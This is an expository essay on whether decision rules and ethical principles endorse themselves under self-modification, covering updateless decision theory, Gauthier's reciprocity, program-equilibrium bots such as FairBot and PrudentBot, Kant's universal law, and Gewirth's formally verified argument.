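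So no rewrite is worth more than the best ordinary act. At step 7 the agent drops the remark about Tuesday because it already knows that it will do whatever looks best. It relies on its later self without predicting what that self will do. An earlier form of the theorem used a simpler coordination assumption, that learning what the agent does on one day never changes what is best on the other. Both versions of the assumption can fail in the button game, because green is part of the best pair of choices but red may look better on its own.

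Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes severe limits on self-modification, since a real rewrite would usually change more than one later choice. They expect to be able to relax these limits, though perhaps not entirely for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change, because they go on for ever.

The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues permits some reasoning of this kind, but no program can satisfy the principle.

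Faith in joint argmax is the most troubling assumption. It requires the agent to know the value of its later choice, or to overestimate that value, before knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They concede that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle, which was their reason for turning to UDT 1.0.

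Fine-grained fairness is also more demanding than it looks. Suppose an agent and its twin are identical on Monday but will receive different news before they meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma on Tuesday. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday so that it will cooperate, it can infer that its twin has done the same. If it only pretends to rewrite itself and then cooperates on Tuesday, it can infer that its twin also pretended, but not that the twin will cooperate after hearing different news. Rewriting may therefore be worth more than pretending, and UDT 1.0 would recommend it. UDT 1.1 avoids the problem if the twins share a single policy covering both kinds of news.

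Attempts to extend the theorems have gone slowly. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (2025) describes following up Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that separate instances of a UDT agent might communicate. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and Demski had to start over on several drafts of a formal one. Demski has since given lower priority to perfecting decision theory, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile published by the AI safety mentoring programme MATS. The newer work is about when a logical inductor representing human science should trust one representing AI, and it allows both to update on what they learn.

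### Bound to a poor prior

A UDT agent uses its prior to judge every act, however much it learns later. This is harmless in textbook problems, because the prior matches the description of the problem. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

Suppose that Omega returns every week and asks the agent for another $10 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $100 every week instead. The agent has known since the first week that the coin landed heads, so it knows it will never receive the $100. It still pays for as long as Omega keeps asking, because the bargain is as good as ever when judged by its prior.

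Odd possibilities in the prior can do more damage. Suppose an agent gives a 1 per cent chance to a world in which an eccentric judge pays $10,000 to any agent that would refuse Omega. Refusing is worth 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, while paying is worth 0.99 × $45, or about $45. The agent will refuse Omega even after it has overwhelming evidence that the judge does not exist. Designers cannot simply leave such possibilities out, because an agent has to start with many hypotheses, some of them strange, to learn which kind of world it is in.

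The difficulty is worse for an agent that also needs time to think. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible". If its probabilities come from logical induction, its early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has not yet worked out how they bear on one another. UDT would require the agent to honour commitments it would have made on the basis of those early beliefs.

They use another version of counterfactual mugging to show what they want instead. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. In one variant, Omega asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses. UDT 1.1 then uses those tosses to estimate the chance of heads, h, and pays if 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, that is, if h is below 10/11.

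In the other variant, Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. After tails, Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. Consider a sequence of practice tosses that has probability r. Deciding to pay after that sequence costs at most $10 × r and brings in ½ × $100 × r = $50 × r. So the agent should pay no matter which practice tosses it sees, even if almost all of them were heads.

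UDT 1.1 takes account of evidence about the coin exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, acting on its improved beliefs unless it has a good reason to ignore them, but they do not know what conditions on the prior would achieve this. It is also unclear what should count as an observation when an agent changes its mind by thinking. A logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence describing all those probabilities would be much longer than any of the sentences that have one. Demski and Martín Soto devised a form of UDT for such reasoners in 2023, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

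The LessWrong entry describes "open-minded" updatelessness as a compromise in which the agent changes some of its probabilities without updating fully on its evidence. This could free it from the judge and from Omega's weekly visits. But any updating can lead the agent to want a different rule. If it knows before the toss that it will update after heads and then refuse to pay, it would prefer to prevent this. An agent that learns in this way may have to give up some of the stability that made UDT attractive.

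Using UDT 1.1 to choose a decision theory would not reveal a poor prior. Policy Fairness concerns the agent's expectations, and the proof does not require them to be accurate. An agent that believes in the judge may be as satisfied with its decision theory as one that does not believe in the judge.

### Fair worlds, and the rational act

For any decision theory, there is some world in which it recommends its own rejection. If some being pays $1,000,000 to every agent that does not follow UDT, a UDT agent that expects this has good reason to adopt a different theory. Demski and colleagues assume fairness because they think no tiling theorem is possible without it. Rejecting itself in one contrived world does not show that a theory is defective, so testing whether a theory recommends itself is informative only once people agree on which worlds to include.

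Policy Fairness suits UDT because it allows a world to reward an agent for what it would have done in circumstances that never arose, as Omega does when it pays out after tails. A defender of CDT might object that such a world already rewards agents for the kind of agent they are. In a world that responds only to what agents actually do, like the one Everitt and colleagues modelled, CDT would also have little reason to change. CDT fails the test because some worlds contain predictors, and its critics and defenders disagree about whether those worlds are fair.

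CDT's defenders can also reply more directly by accepting that an agent should become a one-boxer before the prediction, while holding that two-boxing is still the rational act afterwards, because the best disposition to acquire may sometimes lead to irrational acts. The essay *Coherent Care* quotes William MacAskill's version, which applies CDT separately to acts and to kinds of person. On this version, defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although "the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates". David Gauthier had rejected this separation and held that rational agents act on the policy it was best to adopt.

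*Coherent Care* argues against the reply by distinguishing two jobs for a decision theory: advising someone who already faces a choice, and specifying an agent that will do well across many problems. Someone designing an agent has to ask how that kind of agent could come to face the problem at all.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, for example, both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees both boxes full gets more by taking both, and CDT and EDT each recommend this. But if Omega predicts well, agents that follow this recommendation will rarely see the large box full.

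The same reasoning also protects CDT from one objection. In another standard problem, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking to people who enjoy it. But if they all follow CDT, they will smoke whether or not they have the gene, so among them smoking will not be a sign of cancer. The problem's statistics therefore cannot be true of CDT's followers, and *Coherent Care* concludes that the problem should not count against CDT. The philosopher David Lewis had taken a different view of such cases, because he thought decision theory should also be able to advise people who are only partly rational and do not know themselves well.

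UDT scores highest if agents are judged by their average winnings across problems like transparent Newcomb, but anyone who thinks rationality is a property of single acts can reject that measure. *Coherent Care* also concedes that UDT has the disadvantage of needing a prior as well as the agent's present beliefs, while CDT and EDT need only the present beliefs.

The essay's other objection is that a single agent's decisions should serve a common purpose, much as an animal's heart, teeth and habits mostly work together. Under CDT, an agent should restrain its Tuesday self on Monday, then wish on Tuesday that it hadn't. This is a real problem for CDT, but it does not show that UDT is right. *Coherent Care* allows that an agent may refuse Omega's request without being at odds with itself, if it cares about how things go in the actual world, whichever way the coin landed. Its present and past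 selves then share a purpose, although neither knew in advance which world that purpose would concern.

Self-recommendation is also too easy to achieve to show that a theory is correct. The Monday and Wednesday agents each keep their own rule, yet they disagree about the same predictor. A rule that required two-boxing and forbade changing the rule would also recommend itself, even to an agent that would gain $979,000 by dropping it.

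Failing the test matters more to someone building an agent than to someone judging an act. If a defender of CDT had to build a machine for a predictor to examine next week, both CDT and UDT would recommend building a one-boxer. The two theories differ only on whether the machine acts rationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind.

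## Does reciprocity choose itself?

An agent that meets its own copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma does best to cooperate if its choice settles what the copy does. Most opponents are not copies. Agents can still cooperate with many of them by following a rule of reciprocity: cooperate with those who cooperate with you, and not with others. Three different questions arise about whether this rule would choose itself:

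- Would an agent that cares only about its own payoff choose to become a reciprocator?
- Would a reciprocator choose to remain one?
- What happens if agents apply reciprocity to the keeping of reciprocity, so that each keeps the rule if the others keep it?

Unless stated otherwise, each player again gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

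### Becoming a reciprocator

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that self-interested people have good reason to become reciprocators. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself given what he expects others to do, so he defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, even though he could gain by defecting, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. Gauthier expected constrained maximisers to do better because, as *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises, others will over time exclude straightforward maximisers from some mutually beneficial arrangements.

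This depends on people being able to tell the two dispositions apart. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator when they meet and is exploited. In all other meetings both people defect and get 1 each.

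Compared with that 1, a constrained maximiser gains 1 by cooperating with another and loses 1 when someone exploits him. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 by exploiting someone. Their expected payoffs are therefore

constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 2rq

and constrained maximisers do better when

p/q > (1 + r)/r.

In an evenly divided population, r is ½, so p must be more than three times q. In Gauthier's example, constrained maximisers cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with one another (p = 2/3) and are exploited in one-fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximisers (q = 1/5). A constrained maximiser then expects 1 + 1/3 − 1/10, or about 1.23, and a straightforward one expects 1.20. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than 11 times q. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than twice q.

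The calculation treats r as fixed while one person chooses. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objected that Gauthier's argument may therefore apply only to a single person joining a population that simply follows rules. If everyone is choosing, r depends on what they choose, and they cannot use the formula to choose until they know what the others will do.

In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) raised the more practical objection that Gauthier did not explain how people internalise the disposition. This is less of a problem for a program that can rewrite its own code.

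### The farmer's second thoughts

Someone could accept Gauthier's calculation and still think that constrained maximisers act irrationally. An example adapted from David Hume illustrates this. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The second farmer helps the first because she can see that he is the kind of person who will help her in return. When her crop ripens, he is about to move away for good, so helping her will take him a day's work and bring him nothing.

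It was clearly in the farmer's interest to be disposed to return help, but it is less clear that returning it is now rational. Gauthier moves from the claim that a disposition is rational to acquire to the claim that it is rational to act on it, a step MacIntosh identifies in *Two Gauthiers?*. In reply, Gauthier judged dispositions, rather than single acts, by how much they benefit the agent. If no other disposition would have served the farmer better than returning help, the choices that express it are rational. If he had been disposed to reconsider when his neighbour's turn came, she would have noticed and not helped him.

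This reply may justify too much. A disposition to carry out terrible threats could also benefit an agent by deterring people, but carrying out a threat that has failed may hurt everyone. Under Gauthier's later, narrower test, an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. The farmer passes because a harvest is worth more to him than a day's work, but someone whose threat has failed does not, because he would have done better never to have made it.

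According to *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 2020), Gauthier compared two arguments about agents whose dispositions are visible to everyone. The argument for straightforward maximisation holds other people's behaviour fixed, in which case an agent always does better by defecting. Gauthier's own argument lets other people respond to the agent's disposition, which makes constrained maximisation the better choice. Defenders and critics of causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem in much the same way.

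An agent that can still rewrite itself does not have to settle whether the farmer's day of work is rational, since even causal decision theory counts other people's later responses as effects of the rewrite. If there are enough reciprocators and they recognise one another well enough, a self-interested agent should become one.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

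The simplest program that cooperates safely is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate in equilibrium, but Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy would make them defect against each other.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analysed a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If everything PA proves is true, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

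Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each one's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one might expect both to fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer or a bad argument for the right one. To see why the two programs cooperate, let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first".

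1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If PA proves B, the first FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so A is true.
3. So if PA proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
4. PA can prove step 3 by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".

Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates. The theorem that kept the reservoir program from trusting its successor also lets these two programs cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. The pair is in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 2 against FairBot. A program that defects gets 1, and a program that cooperates gets 2 if PA proves that it will cooperate and 0 if PA does not.

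This version of FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k characters, and showed that FairBots with this limit cooperate with each other once k is large enough. The result covers any two programs that are "fair", meaning roughly that each cooperates if there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) presents computer-checked proofs of the outcomes when many such programs play against one another.

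Programs can also cooperate without proving anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that run the opponent's code and respond to the result. Each has a small chance of acting without simulating its opponent, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever. Language models can now do some of this analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of strategic reasoning about code.

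### Trading FairBot for PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 2 points, but it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
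|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table, and better against CooperateBot. If an agent wants the highest payoff and might meet a CooperateBot, it should replace FairBot with PrudentBot.

The philosopher Peter Danielson had reached a similar result in *Artificial Morality* (1992), using what he called moral robots to play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. His conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player's cooperation depends on its own, so it exploits players who would cooperate whatever it did.

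A reciprocal cooperator has to find out how its opponent would respond to defection. PrudentBot does this by checking how the opponent treats DefectBot, and Barasz and colleagues proved that some such check is necessary. A program of the type they study that checks only how its opponent will treat it cannot cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot, since both opponents provably cooperate with it.

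PrudentBot makes its second check in a system stronger than PA, one that assumes PA is consistent. PA alone cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with DefectBot. Proving that FairBot defects would therefore require proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. For the same reason, an agent that reasons only in PA could not prove that a FairBot successor would be safe from DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues explain that a program with a limit on proof length would have to allow longer proofs for the second check, and that how much longer is an open problem.

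Whether PrudentBot is a reciprocator depends on the definition. If reciprocity means returning cooperation for cooperation, PrudentBot violates it by defecting against CooperateBot. If it means cooperating only with those whose cooperation depends on one's own, PrudentBot follows the rule and FairBot violates it by cooperating with CooperateBot.

Whether a reciprocator would remain one depends on what else it wants, because FairBot's rule covers moves in a game and not changes to FairBot's code. An agent that uses FairBot only to get a high payoff will give up returning cooperation for a higher one. An agent that values returning cooperation for its own sake will refuse that trade, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

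### Is it wrong to exploit the generous?

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. You are in effect playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, and nobody thinks you should cooperate in return by going out and infecting people.

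The example shows that cooperation alone does not create a debt. But a generous neighbour, unlike the virus, has interests that most people care about. Barasz and colleagues would answer that if you cared enough about your opponent, the payoffs would change and you would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a fair answer about their game, but it makes PrudentBot a model for dealing with a neighbour only if you do not care about her welfare.

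A purely selfish agent may also have reason not to exploit unconditional cooperators, because other agents may punish it for doing so. Suppose a protector treats each opponent as that opponent would treat CooperateBot. It cooperates with FairBot and defects against PrudentBot. Replacing FairBot with PrudentBot then gains 1 point from each CooperateBot and loses 1 from each protector, so it raises the agent's total score only if there are more CooperateBots than protectors. Barasz and colleagues note that no program can be best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of its code. They doubted that agents would often meet the oddest of these opponents, but protectors are less odd, since people do avoid those who cheat trusting people.

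Yet cooperating with unconditional cooperators can make reciprocity less secure. In a population of reciprocators, someone who always cooperates does as well as everyone else, so nothing prevents unconditional cooperators from becoming more common. As their share grows, defectors do better. Reciprocators who want their rule to survive might therefore decide to exploit unconditional cooperators.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports a tournament that includes both policies. One player reads the other's strategy, written in ordinary English, and either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. A language model decides what each strategy requires. The three highest scorers out of nine were all reciprocators of some kind: Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it; Cooperation coalition, which refuses to share with exploiters or with anyone generous enough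 to support them; and Chivalry, a protector.

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry agree that players should share with cooperators and punish exploiters, but disagree about how to treat unconditional cooperators, so they punish each other. In Glass's simulations of populations under strong selection, about 80 per cent of starting mixtures ended with Cooperation coalition among the survivors and almost no unconditional cooperators. In the other 20 per cent, both Chivalry and the unconditional cooperators survived. Protection needed an initial advantage to survive. Exploiting unconditional cooperators was also less tempting than in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because it benefited a player only if there were about five of them for every protector.

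### Keep it if others keep it

Now suppose that agents keep reciprocity in return for others keeping it. The table shows one agent's average payoff in a large population with Gauthier's figures, where p is 2/3 and q is 1/5.

| | All others keep reciprocity | No others keep it |
|---|---|---|
| This agent keeps it | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| This agent drops it | 1.40 | 1.00 |

An agent should keep reciprocity if all the others keep it, and drop it if none do. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although everyone does better when all keep it. Biologists would call reciprocity evolutionarily stable here, since a few straightforward maximisers could not spread through a population of reciprocators, but straightforward maximisation is evolutionarily stable too.

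Rearranging Gauthier's inequality gives the share of reciprocators at which the advantage changes sides:

r = q/(p − q).

With these figures the threshold is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If agents switch to whichever disposition does better, an evenly divided population will move towards reciprocity, and one with 40 per cent reciprocators will move away from it. This answers Franssen's objection only in part, because agents who all choose at once can work out which populations are stable but still need a reason to expect one rather than the other.

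A reciprocator who applies reciprocity to itself in this way should keep the rule among other reciprocators and drop it among people who have dropped it, so the rule undermines itself in some circumstances. However, a reciprocator might reasonably decline to apply the rule to the rule itself. Reciprocity already permits defecting against defectors, so a reciprocator that can recognise them gains nothing by dropping the rule. If it did, it would also have no way to respond when the others began to cooperate again.

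A similar ambiguity arises when two reciprocators meet. Glass points out that "share if they would share with me" is consistent with both mutual sharing and mutual refusal. FairBot avoids mutual refusal because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also consider the reverse program, CupodBot, which defects only if it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. The argument from Löb's theorem also works with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so each finds a proof that the other will defect.

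The same could happen if two agents used proofs to decide whether to keep reciprocity. If each dropped the rule unless it could prove that the other would keep it, both would keep it. If each kept the rule unless it could prove that the other would drop it, both would drop it.

### Who is present, and what they can see

Reciprocity is easier to start when agents can read one another perfectly (q = 0), because reciprocators then lose nothing when they meet defectors. A FairBot among DefectBots gets 1, the same as everyone else, and it gets 2 whenever it meets another FairBot. "None keep" is still an equilibrium, but a few reciprocators can upset it.

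Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Every run reached full cooperation. None of the eight programs could outperform a limited form of FairBot in a population made up entirely of that program, but several could invade a population of CooperateBots. These runs assumed one answer to the open problem about proof lengths, which affects two of the matchups. Under the other answer, about 96 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation.

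They then restricted what the programs could learn about one another, giving each program only a probability for each possible opponent. A program cooperated if it was at least, say, 80 per cent confident that its opponent was one with which it would cooperate. They measured transparency as the percentage by which a program's information reduced its uncertainty about its opponent's identity. At 47 per cent transparency, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed 7 or 14 per cent transparency, depending on the kind of information, and programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs were in the population.

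Agents that cannot read each other's code may be able to use past behaviour instead. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) summarises evolutionary models in which agents that meet repeatedly return favours directly. Agents that meet only once can still help those who have helped others, if others observe what happens and keep track of reputations.

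Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if each player can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An agent that can secretly rewrite itself after others have examined it can make this kind of switch. A self-interested reciprocator may therefore want to make its rule hard to change, or at least let others see how it would change the rule, because otherwise they have no reason to cooperate.

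## Does universalizability pass its own test?

A reciprocator who is thinking of dropping reciprocity has to predict what other agents will do. An agent applying Immanuel Kant's test, published in 1785, instead considers what would happen if everyone acted as the agent proposes to act. The test applies to maxims, the principles on which people act, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to repay". Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to be a universal law. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that Kant treated this as equivalent to acting as though one's maxim were about to become a law of nature.

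Kant used the name "categorical imperative" for the formula of universal law, respect for persons, and autonomy. He thought the three ideas were fundamentally the same, but the philosopher Elijah Millgram points out that they are rather different on the surface. Only the first is a test of universalizability.

A maxim can fail the test by producing a contradiction in conception, as false promising does. If everyone who needed money made false promises, nobody would believe them, so nobody could get money that way. Other maxims produce a contradiction in the will. The maxim "I will never help anyone" could be a law of nature without contradiction. But anyone with purposes may need help to achieve them, so a person who willed this law would be willing the failure of some of their own purposes.

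Hegel objected that such contradictions appear only if we assume some value beforehand. A world in which everyone steals may have no property, but that is a contradiction only for someone who thinks there should be property. Korsgaard answers that the defeated purpose is the agent's own. The borrower who promises falsely wants money, and he would not get it if everyone made false promises.

### Turning the formula on itself

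The formula passes both tests when stated as the maxim "I will act only on maxims that I can will as universal laws". If everyone adopted this maxim, each person could still follow it because, unlike false promising, it does not depend on other people behaving differently. It also seems to defeat no purpose that every agent must have, since people who followed it would keep their promises and sometimes help one another.

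But passing the universalizability test shows only that a maxim is permissible. The maxim "I will tie my left shoe first" also passes, and nobody has to adopt it. To be self-endorsing, the formula must also forbid agents from abandoning it.

Suppose a borrower adopts the maxim "I will drop the universalizability test when it is burdensome", hoping to profit from a false promise. Repaying a loan is usually burdensome, so if everyone followed this maxim, lenders would expect borrowers not to repay. The borrower would get no loan, so his maxim fails in conception. It also fails in the will, because helping others is often burdensome too, so he could not count on help when he needed it.

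Kant's formula of universal law applies to any maxim, including one about changing one's own principles, and it forbids agents to abandon the formula merely for their own advantage. A rule against lying, by contrast, may have no bearing on whether to take a pill that turns people into liars.

Kant's formula is less strict about other reasons for abandoning it. Suppose a blackmailer will kill a million people unless an agent stops using the formula. The maxim "I will stop using the formula if that is the only way to save a million lives" would not defeat its own purpose if everyone followed it, and most people could will that everyone do so. The formula then permits its own removal, much as updateless decision theory recommends its own removal when agents are punished for following it.

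A rival principle may also pass. One candidate is the maxim "I will always do whatever has the best overall results". If everyone followed it, good results would become easier to achieve, so there is no contradiction in conception. A Kantian might find a contradiction in the will, because other people would sacrifice an agent whenever that did enough good, and nobody can pursue purposes after being killed. But the same people would also rescue her whenever that did the most good. If six people are in danger and sacrificing one would save the other five, someone who does not know which of the six she will be has a 5/6 chance of surviving under this policy, and no chance if nobody is willing to make the sacrifice and all six die.

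Even a successful defence of Kantian ethics might not rule out consequentialism, the rival view that the rightness of acts depends on their results. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, supposes that Korsgaard has shown morality to be rationally necessary, and asks whether her account is still consistent with consequentialism.

If the rival passes, the formula lets an agent adopt the rival in its place. Like satisficing, universalizability would then be reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

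### From purposes to rights

The Kantian's complaint about being sacrificed relied on something that agents need whatever their purposes are. Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to derive a whole morality from such needs in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the reasoning, which each agent is supposed to go through from its own point of view:

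1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to succeed in any purpose.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, and that other people ought not to interfere with them. (Disputed)
6. The sufficient reason for my claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must hold that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. (Disputed)

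"Good" in step 2 means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards burglary as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and food; protection from things like theft and broken promises; and advantages, such as education, that increase what a person can do.

Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the rights to freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. It also requires them to help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, if they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves. The argument shows only that every agent must accept that agents have these rights or contradict itself, not that agents actually have them. If the argument works, the principle does much more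 than pass its own test, because no agent could consistently replace it with a rival that denied these rights.

Step 5, which moves from needing something to having a right to it, has drawn much of the criticism. Pomona College's teaching handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) gives an indirect proof of this step. Suppose I deny that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then they may take these things away, and it is acceptable for me not to have them. But as an agent I hold that I must have them, so I have contradicted myself.

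Bernard Williams rejected this step, and Beyleveld's *Williams' False Dilemma* sets out Williams's reasons in order to answer them. Williams accepted that an agent wants to keep its basic freedom and cannot agree to a rule that lets others take it. But the agent might make no rule at all, and might regard interference as neither permissible nor impermissible while still wanting others not to interfere. The indirect proof leaves out this possibility when it moves from "it is false that others ought to refrain" to "others may interfere". Williams also observed that agents want their particular projects to succeed as much as they want anything, yet nobody thinks this gives a burglar a right to succeed.

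Williams allowed that step 7 would be sound if being an agent were enough to give someone a right. But the right at step 5 is what Gewirth calls prudential, because the agent claims it to protect its own interests. According to *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, the right becomes moral only later, through the principle of universalizability, when the agent admits that all other prospective agents have it too. A critique that shares its title with Gewirth's book, *Reason and Morality*, objects that this depends on a controversial view of reasons for action. On another view, each person's needs give that person reasons to act, and consistency requires me only to recognise that this is as true of you as it is of me. A chess player, for example, has good reason to protect his own king but no reason to protect his opponent's.

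Beyleveld replies that Albert cannot think of himself as the particular agent he is without also thinking of himself as an agent. Albert therefore shares with Brenda the properties that justify his claim, and each one's claim binds both of them. This reply answers the charge that Gewirth's argument applies only to agents with no character or history. It does not clearly answer the chess example, since both players' reasons also come from something they share.

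Defining "claiming a right" in a way that supports one of the two disputed steps weakens the other. Any agent can claim a right in the sense of insisting on what it needs, but nothing follows about anyone else's needs. If the claim instead appeals to a reason that others must respect, it extends easily to other agents, but an agent that only wants to succeed has no obvious need to make it.

### What the computer checked

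Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated the argument into Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Their first version proved that each agent must accept "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In 2019 they added a stronger version, in which each agent must accept that every agent has this right.

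The computer confirmed that both conclusions follow from the axioms. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. A program called Nitpick also found a situation, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all the axioms are true. The axioms are therefore consistent, though this does not show that they are true of real agents.

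To make the proof work, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add or spell out several premises:

- **Agency is essential:** anyone who is an agent counts as one from every agent's point of view.
- **Necessary goods create obligations:** if an agent regards something as good simply by virtue of what it is to be an agent, and the thing is possible, then it ought to come about.
- **Ought implies ought to be able:** if something ought to come about, it ought to be possible.
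- **Interference:** someone successfully interferes with something exactly when it cannot come about.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about necessary goods. In the comments to their code, *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as "the weakest implicit premise we could come up with so far". Yet it turns a need into an obligation, which is the move Williams rejected at step 5. The premise also holds for every agent and from every point of view, so Brenda has to accept an obligation that arises from what Albert necessarily values. An egoist would accept the premise only for his own needs. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller rightly observe that the final step, from one agent to all, uses only logic, as Gewirth wanted, but it can do so because the premises already apply to everyone.

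The premise about interference is too strong because it implies that if an earthquake makes it impossible for someone to stay alive, some individual is interfering with her. A more careful definition might avoid this.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller aimed to demonstrate a method rather than to defend Gewirth. Their work makes the dispute more precise, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must now reject a premise or the logic in which the argument is written.

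### A principle that survives every rewrite?

András Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, had called for a formal proof of this kind as a way to make artificial general intelligence safe. A machine cannot square the circle with ruler and compass, however it rewrites its own code, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai wanted to bind machines to morality in the same way. If Gewirth's principle follows from merely being a reasoning agent, no change to an agent's goals could free it from the principle as long as it remained one.

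Kornai turned to mathematics because physical safeguards seemed too unreliable. Kornai calculated that such machines must make no more than one fatal error in about 10⁶⁴ logical operations to keep the danger they pose below that of natural mass extinctions. By contrast, physicists can measure even their best-known quantities to only about 12 digits.

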